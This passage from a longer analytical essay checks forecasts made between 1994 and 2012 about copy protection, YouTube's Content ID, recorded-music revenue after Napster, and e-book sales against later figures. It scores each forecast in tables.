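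TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, published in June 2026, reports that Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, up 14% on the year before, all for 4,454 copyright owners. In more than 90% of cases, the owners took the advertising money instead of blocking the video. By December 2024 they had received more than $12 billion. The total was $2 billion in July 2016, according to Tubefilter, and more than $9 billion in December 2022, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, so owners received roughly $1.5 billion a year from then until December 2024.

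It is hard to tell how often Content ID is wrong. Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of the 2025 claims, but they won 67% of those disputes. According to Google, those wins include cases where the claimant did not reply in time. The low rate of disputes is weak evidence that the other claims were sound, because some uploaders probably don't know that they can object, or don't think a few dollars are worth the trouble. Content ID also misses some unauthorised uploads. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reported that such uploads, many of them recent films from major studios, had drawn more than 250 million views.

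Most of the 2008 respondents who rejected the scenario pictured copy protection on the customer's own machine and asked whether hackers could break it. Brad Templeton, who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote that "copying data is the natural state of computers". The Microsoft engineers had dismissed proposals to put copyright detectors in every household device, because people could disable them and would not want to pay for them. These were good arguments against protection on users' machines, but Content ID runs on YouTube's computers, where users can't tamper with it. The engineers had come close to seeing this when they noted that a central site lets a legal seller show advertisements, collect customer profiles and bill efficiently.

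### How much of the scenario came true

By 2020, most films, streamed music and e-books had strict copy controls, and YouTube was checking every upload against files from copyright owners. Elsewhere, people could copy much as before. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reported that Google's search engine received more than five billion requests to remove links in 2025, although automated systems sent most of them and many of the pages they listed had never been in Google's index.

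The forecast of automatic billing was about half right. Copyright owners get paid without anyone asking for permission or sending an invoice. But on YouTube the advertiser pays and the uploader loses the income, while most viewers pay nothing. On Spotify or Netflix the customer pays the service, which pays the owners.

Copyright owners mostly detected file sharing themselves and asked internet providers to pass on warnings, so the providers did not become informers. American providers did this under a voluntary scheme from 2013 until 2017. In France, owners sent their reports to a public agency, which obtained the customers' names from the providers and sent out warnings. Samuelson's related fear, that law would turn online services into copyright police, came true in Europe, where a 2019 directive obliges large platforms to make serious efforts to keep unlicensed works off their sites. In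 the United States, YouTube took on this role although no law required it to.

Protesters helped stop the 2012 American bills against foreign pirate sites, but large demonstrations in Germany did not stop the European directive.

On balance, the 60% were right to reject the scenario as Pew and Elon worded it, but many did so for the wrong reason, expecting hackers or public resistance to defeat copyright owners. The owners got much of what they wanted by letting a few large companies run the controls and then sharing the revenue.

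### The marks for copy protection

The survey scenario has two rows because its parts held up so differently. Its clause about protests has no row because "rarely" is not a number that can be checked. Pew did not offer the scenario as a forecast, so the scenario's marks show how it would have done as one.

| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
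| White Paper, September 1995 | None given | Without stronger protection, owners keep work offline and the network falls short | Partly right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| White Paper, September 1995 | "The very near future" | Consumers get recordings on demand over the network | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Samuelson, January 1996 | None given | The proposals lead to pay-per-use, the end of fair use and policing by providers | Partly right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
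| Biddle and colleagues, 2002 | None given | Copy protection does not stop sharing | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Right |
| Biddle and colleagues, 2002 | None given | Sellers earn more without locks | Partly right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Pew and Elon scenario, 2008 | 12 years, to 2020 | Strict controls dominate and owners bill users automatically | Partly right | Too vague to score | Right | Partly right |
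| Pew and Elon scenario, 2008 | 12 years, to 2020 | Providers automatically report customers who evade the controls | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Wrong |
| Varian, 2008 | 12 years, to 2020 | Disagreement over standards and competition defeat strict DRM | Partly right | Too vague to score | Right | Partly right |
| Shirky, 2008 | 12 years, to 2020 | New kinds of licence replace the case for DRM | Partly right | Too vague to score | Right | Partly right |
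| Carr, 2008 | 12 years, to 2020 | A monthly fee on internet bills pays for access to most works | Partly right | Too vague to score | Right | Too vague to score |
| boyd, 2008 | 12 years, to 2020 | Controls move into hardware, a disruption follows and works still leak | Partly right | Too vague to score | Right | Partly right |

Where only part of a claim came true, the timing mark covers only that part, so the column makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Carr's mark is the most generous. No large country added an arts fee to internet bills, but Spotify collects a monthly fee and shares out most of the money according to use, which is the same arrangement except that a different company sends the bill. Shirky gets partial credit because YouTube's deals with copyright owners made it profitable for them to leave copies online, although the same owners still require copy protection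 on Netflix. Samuelson's forecast depended on Congress passing the whole plan, and it passed only part. Fair use also survived. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Google could scan millions of library books without permission to make them searchable, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

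## Music revenue and piracy after Napster

Few early forecasts about copyright or copy protection contained a figure, so the size of most predicted changes can't be checked. Forecasts about record sales are easier to check. American labels had their best year up to then in 1999, the year Napster opened, and their sales fell by 42% over the next nine years. Forrester published forecasts for the music business with figures and dates three times during that decline.

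### Forrester's three forecasts

In September 2000 Forrester predicted that record labels would lose $3.1 billion by 2005. According to Forrester's *Music And Book Industries To Lose $4.6 Billion By 2005*, its analyst Eric Scheirer had interviewed 50 entertainment companies, whose executives planned to rely on DRM and lawsuits. Scheirer thought both would fail. He argued that breaking DRM once is enough to defeat it, two years before the Microsoft engineers made the same point, and he expected lawsuits to push listeners towards underground services such as Gnutella.

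Scheirer expected labels to lose revenue both to piracy and to musicians leaving to sell directly to fans, which would become a major trend within about two years, as Paul reported in *Piracy to hurt music firms?* (2000). In this forecast, labels and book publishers would together lose $4.6 billion, while musicians, authors and the companies that served them would gain $5.1 billion. On those figures, total consumer spending would stay about the same.

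In 2002 the Forrester analyst Josh Bernoff denied that downloading had hurt the record labels. His report, *Downloads Did Not Cause The Music Slump, But They Can Cure It*, cited a survey of 1,000 online consumers that showed no drop in CD buying among frequent users of digital music. Bernoff blamed the slump on the recession and competition from video games and DVDs. He expected labels to let customers buy any song and copy it to a disc, and downloading to soar from 2005. He forecast that digital music would earn $2.1 billion by 2007, or 17% of the music business.

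Bernoff changed his mind within a year about the cause of the decline in music sales. His 2003 Forrester report, *CDs And DVDs To Go The Way Of The LP*, used a larger survey, of 4,782 adults and 1,170 people aged 12 to 22. The report found that a fifth of Americans downloaded music and that half of those admitted to buying fewer CDs. Bernoff predicted that downloads would make up 33% of music sales in five years. He also expected lawsuits and convenient legal services to halt the industry's slide, with sales rising by more than half a billion dollars in 2004, and subscription services to take off.

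### What the labels sold

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body for American labels, counts what its members ship and values it at list price, which is more than many shops charged and much more than the labels received. The table below shows figures from RIAA's *2008 Year-End Shipment Statistics* in billions of dollars. "Mobile" is mostly ringtones, and the next column combines subscriptions with royalties from web and satellite radio.

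| Year | Discs, tapes and videos | Downloads | Mobile | Subscriptions and radio | Total | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14.58 | – | – | – | 14.58 | – |
| 2000 | 14.32 | – | – | – | 14.32 | – |
| 2001 | 13.74 | – | – | – | 13.74 | – |
| 2002 | 12.61 | – | – | – | 12.61 | – |
| 2003 | 11.85 | – | – | – | 11.85 | – |
| 2004 | 12.15 | 0.18 | – | 0.01 | 12.35 | 2% |
| 2005 | 11.20 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 12.30 | 9% |
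| 2006 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 11.76 | 16% |
| 2007 | 7.99 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 10.37 | 23% |
| 2008 | 5.76 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 8.48 | 32% |

Forrester gave no base year for its forecast of a $3.1 billion loss. Total sales in 2005 were $2.0 billion below those of 2000 and $2.3 billion below the 1999 peak, so the loss was a quarter to a third smaller than forecast. Sales of discs and tapes fell by the full $3.1 billion from 2000, but digital sales offset $1.1 billion of that. The labels themselves lost less, because shops kept part of the list price. If labels received two-thirds of it, they lost about $1.4 billion, less than half of Forrester's figure.

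Scheirer was right that lawsuits would not end file sharing. Napster was gone by December 2002, but the network that included Kazaa had 3.5 million simultaneous users, according to *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007). In 2006 the main networks together had about 10 million. He was too confident in adding that no business could earn lasting revenue by controlling content, since Spotify later did. Few well-known musicians had left their labels by 2005 either. Radiohead's self-released album, the most famous case, came out in 2007.

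Forrester's 2002 forecast put digital sales at $2.1 billion, or 17% of the music business. The press release did not state the total, but these figures imply about $12.4 billion (2.1 ÷ 0.17), close to the 2002 level. Digital sales were slightly higher than forecast, at $2.4 billion, but the total had fallen to $10.4 billion, so digital's share was 23%. In a $12.4 billion market, the same sales would have been 19%.

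Ringtones also made Forrester's forecast look more accurate. Downloads earned only $1.26 billion in 2007, or 12% of the total. Mobile products added another 8%, and subscriptions and radio royalties about 2%. Forrester had expected people to download songs straight to their phones, so counting mobile sales is fair, but most mobile revenue came from ringtones. Ringtone sales fell by 34% in 2009, according to RIAA's *2009 Year-End Shipment Statistics*.

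Forrester predicted that downloads would make up 33% of music sales in 2008. They made up 19%, though the share for all digital music was close to 33%: the RIAA first reported 32%, then revised it to 34% a year later. That share rose partly because CD sales were collapsing. A third of the market at the 2003 level of sales would have been $3.9 billion, but digital music earned $2.7 billion in 2008.

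The predicted recovery lasted a year. Sales rose by $491 million in 2004, close to the half a billion Forrester had forecast, though discs, tapes and videos accounted for three-fifths of the increase and online sales for the rest. Sales slipped in 2005 and fell faster every year after that, and by 2008 they were 28% below their 2003 level. Forrester predicted the split between discs and files fairly well but did badly on total spending.

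One reason is that online shops sell songs individually. In 2008 RIAA's members sold just over a billion single downloads at an average of 99 cents, but only 57 million digital albums. The average CD had a list price of about $14, while a customer who wanted only two of its songs could now download them for $2. Legal downloads could therefore replace CDs and still leave the labels with less money, even without illegal copying.

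### Whether downloading caused the slump

Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, changed his mind twice in 2002. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he had argued that downloading would eventually do serious harm. By June he had doubts, which he explained in a Salon interview, *File sharing* (2002). Estimates at the time suggested that people worldwide were downloading about one and a half times as much music as they bought on CD, counting ten songs as an album. Yet American CD sales were down only 5%, which the recession might explain. Liebowitz said that if sales did not fall by at least 15 to 20% within a year or so, file sharing was having a very small effect.

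Sales did not recover, and by the autumn he had collected 30 years of figures. In a summary published by Blogcritics, he reported that incomes had never had much influence on record sales, so the recession did not explain the decline well. He did not accept the claim that downloading would destroy the industry, which he called the "annihilation hypothesis". He roughly estimated that sales would drop somewhat more in 2003 and then begin to level off, with downloading responsible for a decline of about 20%.

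For a while this looked like the best forecast anyone had made about the slump. CD shipments in 2003 were 21% below their 2000 level, which also met the test Liebowitz had set in June, and they rose slightly in 2004. Then they fell again, and by 2008 they were 59% below the 2000 level. Liebowitz also deserves credit for saying in advance what evidence would change his mind, and for changing it when that evidence appeared. He complained that people who had praised him for following the data in June called him inconsistent when he did the same a few months later.

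Liebowitz's later work put more of the blame on downloading. Liebowitz (2004), *Will MP3 Downloads Annihilate the Record Industry?*, concluded that downloads reduced sales but that it was unclear whether the damage would be fatal. In 2006 he found the evidence that file sharing had caused the fall in CD sales "compelling", according to *Liebowitz (2006b)* in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of research. According to the catalogue's entry for a study of sales in different cities, *Liebowitz (2008)*, without file sharing, record sales would have kept growing from 1998 to 2003 at close to their historical rate.

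Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They obtained the logs of two file-sharing servers for the last 17 weeks of 2002 and matched 260,889 songs downloaded by American users with tracks on 680 albums, for which they had weekly sales. Simply comparing downloads with sales would have been misleading, because popular albums are both downloaded and bought more. To isolate the effect of downloads, they used German school holidays. German teenagers supplied many of the files, so Americans could find and copy songs faster when those teenagers were at home with their computers on, but the holidays gave Americans no other reason to buy more or fewer CDs.

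One study found that the effect of downloads on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even on its least precise estimates, file sharing reduced sales by at most 24.1 million albums a year, about 3% of the total and less than a third of the fall in 2002. The researchers thought most downloaders would never have bought the music. They also noted that households without a computer had cut their spending on CDs by 43% between 1999 and 2004. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these households were a shrinking group and probably an increasingly poor and elderly one.

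Liebowitz disputed the use of German school holidays to measure the effect of file sharing. He calculated that a typical holiday would have raised the supply of files to Americans by only 0.14%, far too little to measure, and pointed out that German children are at home at Christmas, when record sales peak everywhere. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016), Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that he had left out vocational students over 17 and children under 12, that the share of German pupils on holiday had ranged from 0 to 100% during their study, and that dropping December from the data changed nothing. These replies are reasonable, but they do not address a more basic limit of the design, which measures whether downloads of an album reduce sales of that album. Someone who stops buying CDs because free music is always available reduces the sales of every album,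 including those that nobody downloads.

Both sides later reviewed the research and again reached different conclusions. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote that most studies find some displacement of sales by file sharing, with a typical estimate of about 20%, and that other changes must therefore have mattered a great deal. They argued that the 1990s were unusual, because revenue rose by about 75% after inflation as people bought CDs of records they already owned. A similar fall of 30 to 40% had followed the peak of vinyl in the late 1970s, long before file sharing. Liebowitz (2016), in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales*, converted each study's result into the share of the decline that file sharing caused, and found that most estimates were large enough to account for the whole decline up to about 2005.

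Rob and Waldfogel, two economists who surveyed college students, found that every five albums downloaded displaced one purchase, a rate of 20%. If people worldwide were downloading one and a half times as much music as they bought, that rate would reduce the industry's sales by 30%. American sales had fallen by only 14% from their peak by 2002, so the estimate of downloads was probably too high, or students were not typical. With the same estimate of downloads, even a 10% displacement rate would have explained the whole fall.

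File sharing was probably the main cause of the slump until about 2005, but its role afterwards is less clear. CultureCase (2016), a research digest from King's College London, notes that most of the data Liebowitz reviewed came from before 2005, and that iTunes and the 2008 recession make the later years harder to interpret. American revenue had fallen by 70% by 2013. By then people could buy single songs and, increasingly, subscribe to streaming services.

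### New music after Napster

Copyright exists to encourage new work, and record companies' losses matter to listeners mainly if they lead to less good music. The economist Joel Waldfogel, who had surveyed the college students with Rob, tested whether this had happened. Napster had reduced the revenue from a recording, but cheaper equipment and online distribution had reduced the cost of making and releasing one, so the net effect on the supply of good music was unclear in theory.

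Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, found no sign that the quality of new music had fallen since Napster. He built three indices of quality that did not depend on his own taste. One used critics' retrospective lists of the best music to count the admired records from each year. The other two used sales and airplay, on the principle that good music lasts. If people buy and play songs from 1995 more than songs from 1985, after allowing for age, then 1995 was the better year. These two indices suggested that quality had risen since Napster.

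AcaWiki's *Bye, Bye, Miss American Pie?*, a summary of an earlier version of this research, acknowledges that nobody can observe the music people would have made without file sharing. Cheaper recording might have produced an even better decade if musicians had also been paid more. But a large fall in revenue did not lead to the shortage of good music that many people feared, partly because many musicians no longer faced the $100,000 recording cost described in the first section. Most arguments about free copying had assumed that cost.

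### A million lost jobs

The largest number in the piracy debate came from *Building a Digital Economy* (2010), which TERA Consultants wrote for an anti-piracy campaign run by the International Chamber of Commerce. TERA estimated that piracy had cost the European Union's film, television, music and software industries €9.9 billion and 186,400 jobs in 2008. It projected that, unless governments acted, these industries could lose a total of "as much as" €240 billion by 2015, along with 1.2 million jobs. A music industry press release, carried by Top40-Charts, put the job losses at "more than" 1.2 million.

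The 1.2 million lost jobs came from the higher of TERA's two scenarios, which assumed that losses would grow as fast as all consumer internet traffic, including legal video. The lower scenario projected 611,300 lost jobs. It assumed that losses would grow at about 18% a year, the rate at which Cisco, the network equipment maker, expected file-sharing traffic to grow. Joe Karaganis explained in the Social Science Research Council's *Piracy and Jobs in Europe* that TERA multiplied the number of illegal copies by the fraction it assumed had replaced a sale, and then by the retail price. It divided the result by average pay to get jobs, then doubled that number to allow for suppliers.

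Karaganis objected mainly that people who save money on a DVD spend it on something else, which supports other jobs, and that Hollywood had about 80% of the European film market, so much of the lost revenue would have left Europe anyway. TERA admitted in the last paragraph of its report's final appendix that it had not separated local works from foreign ones, because it lacked the data.

Employment in the European Union's creative industries rose from 3.47 million in 2011 to 3.64 million in 2015, according to Oliver & Ohlbaum and Analysys Mason's *The impact of the internet and digitalization on the European creative sector* (2017). Google paid for the study and had an interest in a positive result, but the consultants drew the jobs figures largely from official statistics. For the earlier years, Karaganis wrote on Infojustice that employment grew by about 6% in film and television and by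 6.7% in computer programming between 2008 and 2011. Those industries were the most exposed to piracy, while publishing, which was less exposed, shrank by 9%.

TERA could argue that there would have been even more jobs without piracy, and employment figures cannot rule that out. But a loss of 1.2 million jobs is still implausible. Film, television and recorded music together employed about 740,000 people in the European Union, so even if all of them had lost their jobs, more than a third of the losses would have had to be at software companies and suppliers. The traffic forecast was also too high. Growth of 18% a year would have increased file sharing by 170% between 2008 and 2014, but Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf calculated from Cisco's later figures that it grew by a little over 40%.

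### Revenue since streaming

The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI) counts the wholesale money that reaches labels, distributors and artists worldwide. That revenue fell to $13.1 billion in 2014 and has grown every year since. It reached $31.7 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026). Paid subscriptions, with 837 million users, brought in 52.4% of the 2025 total. All streaming, including ad-supported services, made up 69.6%, while downloads and other digital sales had shrunk to 2.5%, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report* (2026).

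IFPI's total of $31.7 billion is a record before adjusting for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 93% between 1999 and 2025, so that total is worth about $16.4 billion in 1999 dollars, compared with worldwide wholesale revenue of more than $20 billion in 1999. After inflation, the industry has only partly recovered from its decline after Napster.

RIAA has changed how it measures American music revenue. Its *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue* (2026) gives $11.5 billion for 2025 at wholesale value, which is not comparable with the 1999 peak of $14.58 billion at list price. The last list-price total was $17.7 billion, for 2024. That is more than a third below the 1999 peak, which comes to about $27.5 billion in 2024 dollars.

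The title of Forrester's 2003 forecast predicted that the CD would go the way of the LP. CD sales in the United States did collapse, from 942.5 million in 2000 to 29.5 million in 2025. But LPs outsold CDs in 2025, with 46.8 million sold, and earned more than three times as much.

### Who saw subscriptions coming

Many people foresaw music on demand, and the idea predates commercial use of the Web. In his 1994 book *Copyright's Highway*, Stanford law professor Paul Goldstein described a "celestial jukebox". He imagined a satellite holding a vast store of music, films and text, from which subscribers could order anything at any time and pay for each order. The Clinton administration's lawyers borrowed the phrase a year later. Goldstein predicted the service correctly and, unlike Barlow, expected copyright to support it. But the service did not need a satellite, and most listeners pay by the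 month rather than by the song.

David Bowie came closer on price. He told the *New York Times* in June 2002 that music would become "like running water or electricity" and that the whole business would change within ten years. Zittrain used the word "utility" for Spotify and Netflix 17 years later. In the same interview, Bowie said he was confident that copyright would not exist in ten years, and he advised musicians to get used to touring. He was right about how people would get music but wrong about copyright, since streaming services depend on copyright licences.

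Even people who understood the business had trouble predicting when subscriptions would catch on. Labels already sold them in 2002, through services such as pressplay and MusicNet, but few people wanted them. Bernoff thought this was because each service offered songs from only a few labels and made it hard to copy them to a disc or a portable player. He concluded that people wanted to own songs, and for about ten years he was right. In 2008 American subscription revenue was $188 million, 2% of the market and falling. Smartphones probably changed this, because people with a data connection could play almost any song anywhere and had little reason to own a copy. By 2015, 77% of people in the European Union had a smartphone, according to Oliver & Ohlbaum and Analysys Mason. When IFPI published its figures for 2014, Spotify had 15 million subscribers and CDs were still the industry's largest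 source of income, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (2025). By 2024 Spotify had 263 million subscribers.

Liebowitz was too pessimistic about legal downloads. In June 2002 he thought it might take a decade for labels to sell downloads at a reasonable price, because the big record shops would object. Apple began selling songs for 99 cents ten months later.

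### The marks for music

Forrester's forecasts take up seven rows because each forecast contained claims that turned out differently. Its predictions about books and about musicians' and authors' earnings appear under those subjects.

| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, September 2000 | 5 years, to 2005 | Labels lose $3.1 billion to piracy and departing artists | Right | Partly right | Right | Partly right |
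| Forrester, September 2000 | None given | Neither DRM nor lawsuits stop file sharing | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Right |
| Forrester, 2002 | 5 years, to 2007 | Digital music earns $2.1 billion | Right | Right | Right | Partly right |
| Forrester, 2002 | 5 years, to 2007 | Growth returns, with total sales of about $12.4 billion | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Forrester, 2003 | 5 years, to 2008 | Downloads make up 33% of sales | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right |
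| Forrester, 2003 | 5 years, to 2008 | Lawsuits and legal services halt the slide | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Partly right |
| Forrester, 2003 | None given | Subscription services take off | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Liebowitz, autumn 2002 | None given | Sales fall a little more in 2003, then level off, with downloads costing about 20% | Partly right | Wrong | Right | Partly right |
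| TERA, March 2010 | 5 years, to 2015 | Piracy costs the European Union 611,300 to 1.2 million jobs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Goldstein, 1994 | None given | People order any work on demand from a central store and pay for it | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Bowie, June 2002 | 10 years, to 2012 | Music becomes a utility | Right | Too vague to score | Partly right | Too vague to score |
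| Bowie, June 2002 | 10 years, to 2012 | Copyright ceases to exist | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Too vague to score |

The least deserved mark in the table is the "right" for the size of Forrester's $12.4 billion forecast. The actual total was 16% lower, which is within the limit of a quarter, but Forrester expected growth to return, and the industry was instead losing more than a tenth of its sales in a year. The size mark for the 33% forecast is based on downloads alone, following its literal wording. Counting all digital music would raise both the size and timing marks to "right". Downloads alone reached 26% of sales in 2009 and passed a third around 2011, a delay factor of about 1.6. Revenue did eventually stop falling, mostly because of legal services, but it started to grow again only after 2014, which took at least 12 years rather than the five Forrester had allowed.

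Liebowitz's mark for size assumes that his 20% figure described the low point of sales. If it described only the part of the decline that downloading caused, his mark would depend on which economists are right, and it would be much better under his own analysis than under Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's. TERA's forecast of "as much as" 1.2 million could not be proved wrong by any lower outcome, so the marks treat its two scenarios as a range. Bowie's forecast that music would become a utility gets a delay factor of 1.7 because streaming first earned more than half of the world's recorded-music revenue in 2019.

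## The e-book market

In September 2000 Forrester forecast that record labels would lose $3.1 billion by 2005 and that book publishers would lose $1.5 billion in the same way. Publishers suffered no such losses, partly because hardly anyone was reading books on a screen. Most analysts expected that to change quickly. Between November 1999 and early 2001, five firms forecast American e-book sales. Four overestimated the market by at least a factor of five, and the fifth had forecast almost no sales.

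### Five forecasts of one market

In November 1999 the investment bank Veronis Suhler expected no significant e-book sales to consumers through 2003, according to Publishers Weekly. Bob Broadwater, its managing director for consumer books, said buyers would need to see "easily understood benefits" over print, and he saw none for general books. However, the bank expected online bookstores to sell $2.7 billion of books a year by 2003.

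Four months later Andersen Consulting, now called Accenture, told the annual meeting of the Association of American Publishers (AAP) that consumer e-book sales would probably reach $2.3 billion by 2005 and might reach $3.4 billion. The AAP had commissioned the study because, according to *AAP Names Task Force To Create E-book Standards* (Milliot, 2000), it wanted an "action plan" that would let publishers set technical standards before an outsider did. A large market made the plan look urgent. The publishers doubted the figures but set up the task force anyway. Andersen also expected the number of reading devices to grow from 30,000 to 28 million. E-Commerce Times reported that the $2.3 billion would be 10% of the market and that about a third of it would come at the expense of paper books.

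Milliot (2000) reported in *Two Studies See Healthy Book Market Ahead* that PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) expected e-books to make up 26% of all books sold in 2004 and bring in $5.4 billion, half of it from trade books (general books for consumers). The research firm IDC forecast much lower sales, growing from $9 million in 2000 to $414 million in 2004, according to E-Commerce Times' *E-Book Industry Set to Explode*.

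Forrester's forecast of $7.8 billion by 2005 was the largest, and people have misread it ever since as an e-book forecast. The figure covered books printed to order, digital textbooks and e-books together, and e-books for reading devices made up only $251 million of it. Forrester's press release was titled *eBooks Will Flop, But Print-On-Demand And Digital Textbooks Will Thrive*. Its analyst Daniel O'Brien thought the drawbacks of reading on a screen would put off "all but the most motivated readers". Hawkins's post-mortem on the e-book boom, *Electronic Books* (2002), quoted the $7.8 billion as an e-book forecast, conceding only that it might include print on demand, and others repeated it from there.

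PwC and IDC also counted print on demand, and PwC added anything downloaded from the internet. The firms disagreed on the size of the market in 2000, which IDC put at $9 million and Forrester at $383 million. Lightning Print, an on-demand printer, alone expected retail sales of $25 million that year. IDC's forecast looks modest mainly because it started from such a low figure. It implied 46-fold growth in four years, compared with 20-fold growth in five years for Forrester's total.

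### Sales in 2004 and 2005

Two trade bodies published different figures for e-book sales. The quarterly totals in the International Digital Publishing Forum's *Industry Statistics* add up to $9.6 million for 2004 and $10.8 million for 2005. Only 12 to 15 publishers reported, and these are wholesale figures, so shoppers may have paid up to twice as much. The Association of American Publishers first estimated 2005 sales at nearly $179 million, according to Book Business' *E-book Standards Introduced to Publishers*, then cut this to $43.8 million, the figure in Publishers Weekly's *Industry Sales Flat in '06* (2007).

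The table divides each forecast by actual sales. The lower ratio uses the AAP's $43.8 million for both years, which makes the forecasts for 2004 look more accurate than they were. The higher ratio uses the forum's figures, doubled to approximate retail prices.

| Forecast | Amount | What it counted | Forecast ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veronis Suhler, for 2003 | "Not significant" | Consumer e-books | No figure |
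| Andersen, for 2005 | $2.3 billion | Consumer e-books | 53 to 106 |
| PwC, for 2004 | $2.7 billion | Trade e-books, print on demand and downloads | 62 to 140 |
| PwC, for 2004 | $5.4 billion | The same for all kinds of book | 123 to 281 |
| IDC, for 2004 | $414 million | E-books and print on demand | 9 to 22 |
| Forrester, for 2005 | $251 million | E-books for reading devices | 6 to 12 |
| Forrester, for 2005 | $7.8 billion | The same, plus custom printing and digital textbooks | 178 to 360 |

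The ratios make a forecast look less accurate than it was if it counted printing on demand or textbooks, because the sales figures leave those out. This doesn't affect the ratio for Andersen's forecast, which counted neither.

### What was missing in 2000

Andersen based its forecast on interviews with about 600 consumers, more than half of whom said they would use digital devices for entertainment "under the right conditions", according to Accenture's *U.S. Market for Digital Music, Video and Books* (2000). In a survey that summer of 2,880 people who had attended trade shows on publishing technology, only 12% thought they were likely to buy an e-book under existing conditions, according to Publishers Weekly's *E-Publishing* (2000). Ordinary readers were probably even more reluctant than these people in the trade.

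Hawkins listed several problems with early e-books. Many of the devices had poor screens, and one aimed at students cost $1,150. Finding and downloading a book took a long time, and there were too few titles to justify buying a device. In Mobile Opportunity's *Removing the Middleman, Part 3*, a former marketing executive at SoftBook, which made one of the first devices, described the shortage of titles as circular, because readers would not buy a device until it had millions of books and publishers would not supply the books until the device had millions of users.

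Amazon solved these problems together in November 2007 with the first Kindle, which cost $399. Its screen reflected light as paper does, which made long reading comfortable, and its free mobile connection let a customer buy a book and start reading in about a minute. Amazon opened with about 90,000 titles and sold most new bestsellers for $9.99, often less than it paid the publisher. By 2010 the cheapest Kindle cost $139. Publishers had a reason to supply files because millions of people already bought paper books from Amazon.

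Andersen had wanted open standards, so that people could read any e-book on any device. Instead, one company sold both the device and the books, in a locked format that tied them together. Peter Jovanovich, the publishing executive who had pushed for Andersen's study, had hoped to prevent this.

The pessimists of the early 2000s did no better than the optimists. In the 2002 CBS News report *E-Book Story Fails To Unfold*, David Card, an analyst at Jupiter Media Metrix, said that "E-books were a dumb idea". In 2006 the former SoftBook executive guessed that e-books would take over once a fifth of book buyers had switched, and calculated that this would happen in 2032 at the growth rate of the time. E-books reached a fifth of trade sales in 2012.

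### Growth and plateau

E-book sales were $67 million in 2007, according to the Association of American Publishers' *Industry Statistics 2007* (2008). By 2010 they were $878 million, or 6.4% of trade sales, according to beSpacific's *BookStats Publishing Formats Highlights*. Publishers Weekly's *BEA 2013* (2013) puts the share at 16% for 2011 and 20% for 2012, when sales passed $3 billion.

The 10% share that Andersen had expected by 2005 arrived in 2011, after eleven years instead of five, a delay factor of 2.2. Sales passed $2.3 billion in 2012, a delay factor of 2.4. Andersen was right that e-books would become a business of this size, but the growth came too late for those who had invested in 2000. By the middle of 2002, Random House and AOL Time Warner had given up their e-book ventures, and Barnes & Noble's self-publishing site, MightyWords, had closed.

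Growth then stopped. The Association of American Publishers (AAP) has revised its figures for these years more than once, so the peak could be anywhere from 2012 to 2014. Publishers Weekly's *Book Sales Down Slightly in 2015* (2016) gives sales of $3.20 billion for 2014 and $2.84 billion for 2015. Sales in 2016 were $2.26 billion, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trade Sales Were a Bright Spot in a Dark Year for Sales* (2017). The AAP's *AAP StatShot Annual Report* for 2025 puts them at $2.2 billion, which is about 10% of trade sales and, after inflation, about half the 2014 figure. Before adjusting for inflation, the 2025 market was almost exactly the size Andersen had forecast for 2005.

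The official figures probably miss some sales. Amazon paid nearly $700 million in 2025 to the self-publishers and small presses in its Kindle Unlimited subscription. According to The New Publishing Standard, the trade figures include none of this money. Adding it would raise the e-book share to about 13%. But the AAP says its annual estimate draws on research into self-publishing, so that estimate may already include part of the money.

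### The end of print

Forecasters who had seen only the years of fast growth expected print to collapse. In August 2010 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, said printed books would be gone in five years (Adweek, *Nicholas Negroponte Says Books Will Be Gone In 5 Years*). He meant that digital books would replace them as the dominant form, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in *Nicolas Negroponte*, kjk's post on a forum for e-book readers. Five years later, e-books had 17% of trade sales. The futurist David Houle forecast the e-book share for six years between 2010 and 2025. His forecasts of 15% for 2011 and 20% for 2012 were almost exactly right, but he then predicted 40% for 2015, 60% for 2020 and 75% for 2025.

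PwC's second large error was its June 2012 forecast that e-books would make up half of American consumer spending on books by 2016, reported in infoDOCKET's *What Will the Global eBook Market Look Like in 2016* (2012). The share in 2016 was about 14%.

Forrester did much better. In 2010 it forecast sales of almost $3 billion in 2015, according to the website History of Information, and actual sales were $2.84 billion. Forrester had surveyed 4,000 people and found that the few who bought e-books were the heaviest readers. The average e-book reader already read 41% of books in digital form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ebook sales headed for $1 billion* (2010). This helps explain the plateau, because heavy readers gained most from a cheap device full of novels and so switched first. Their spending made it look as if everyone else would follow.

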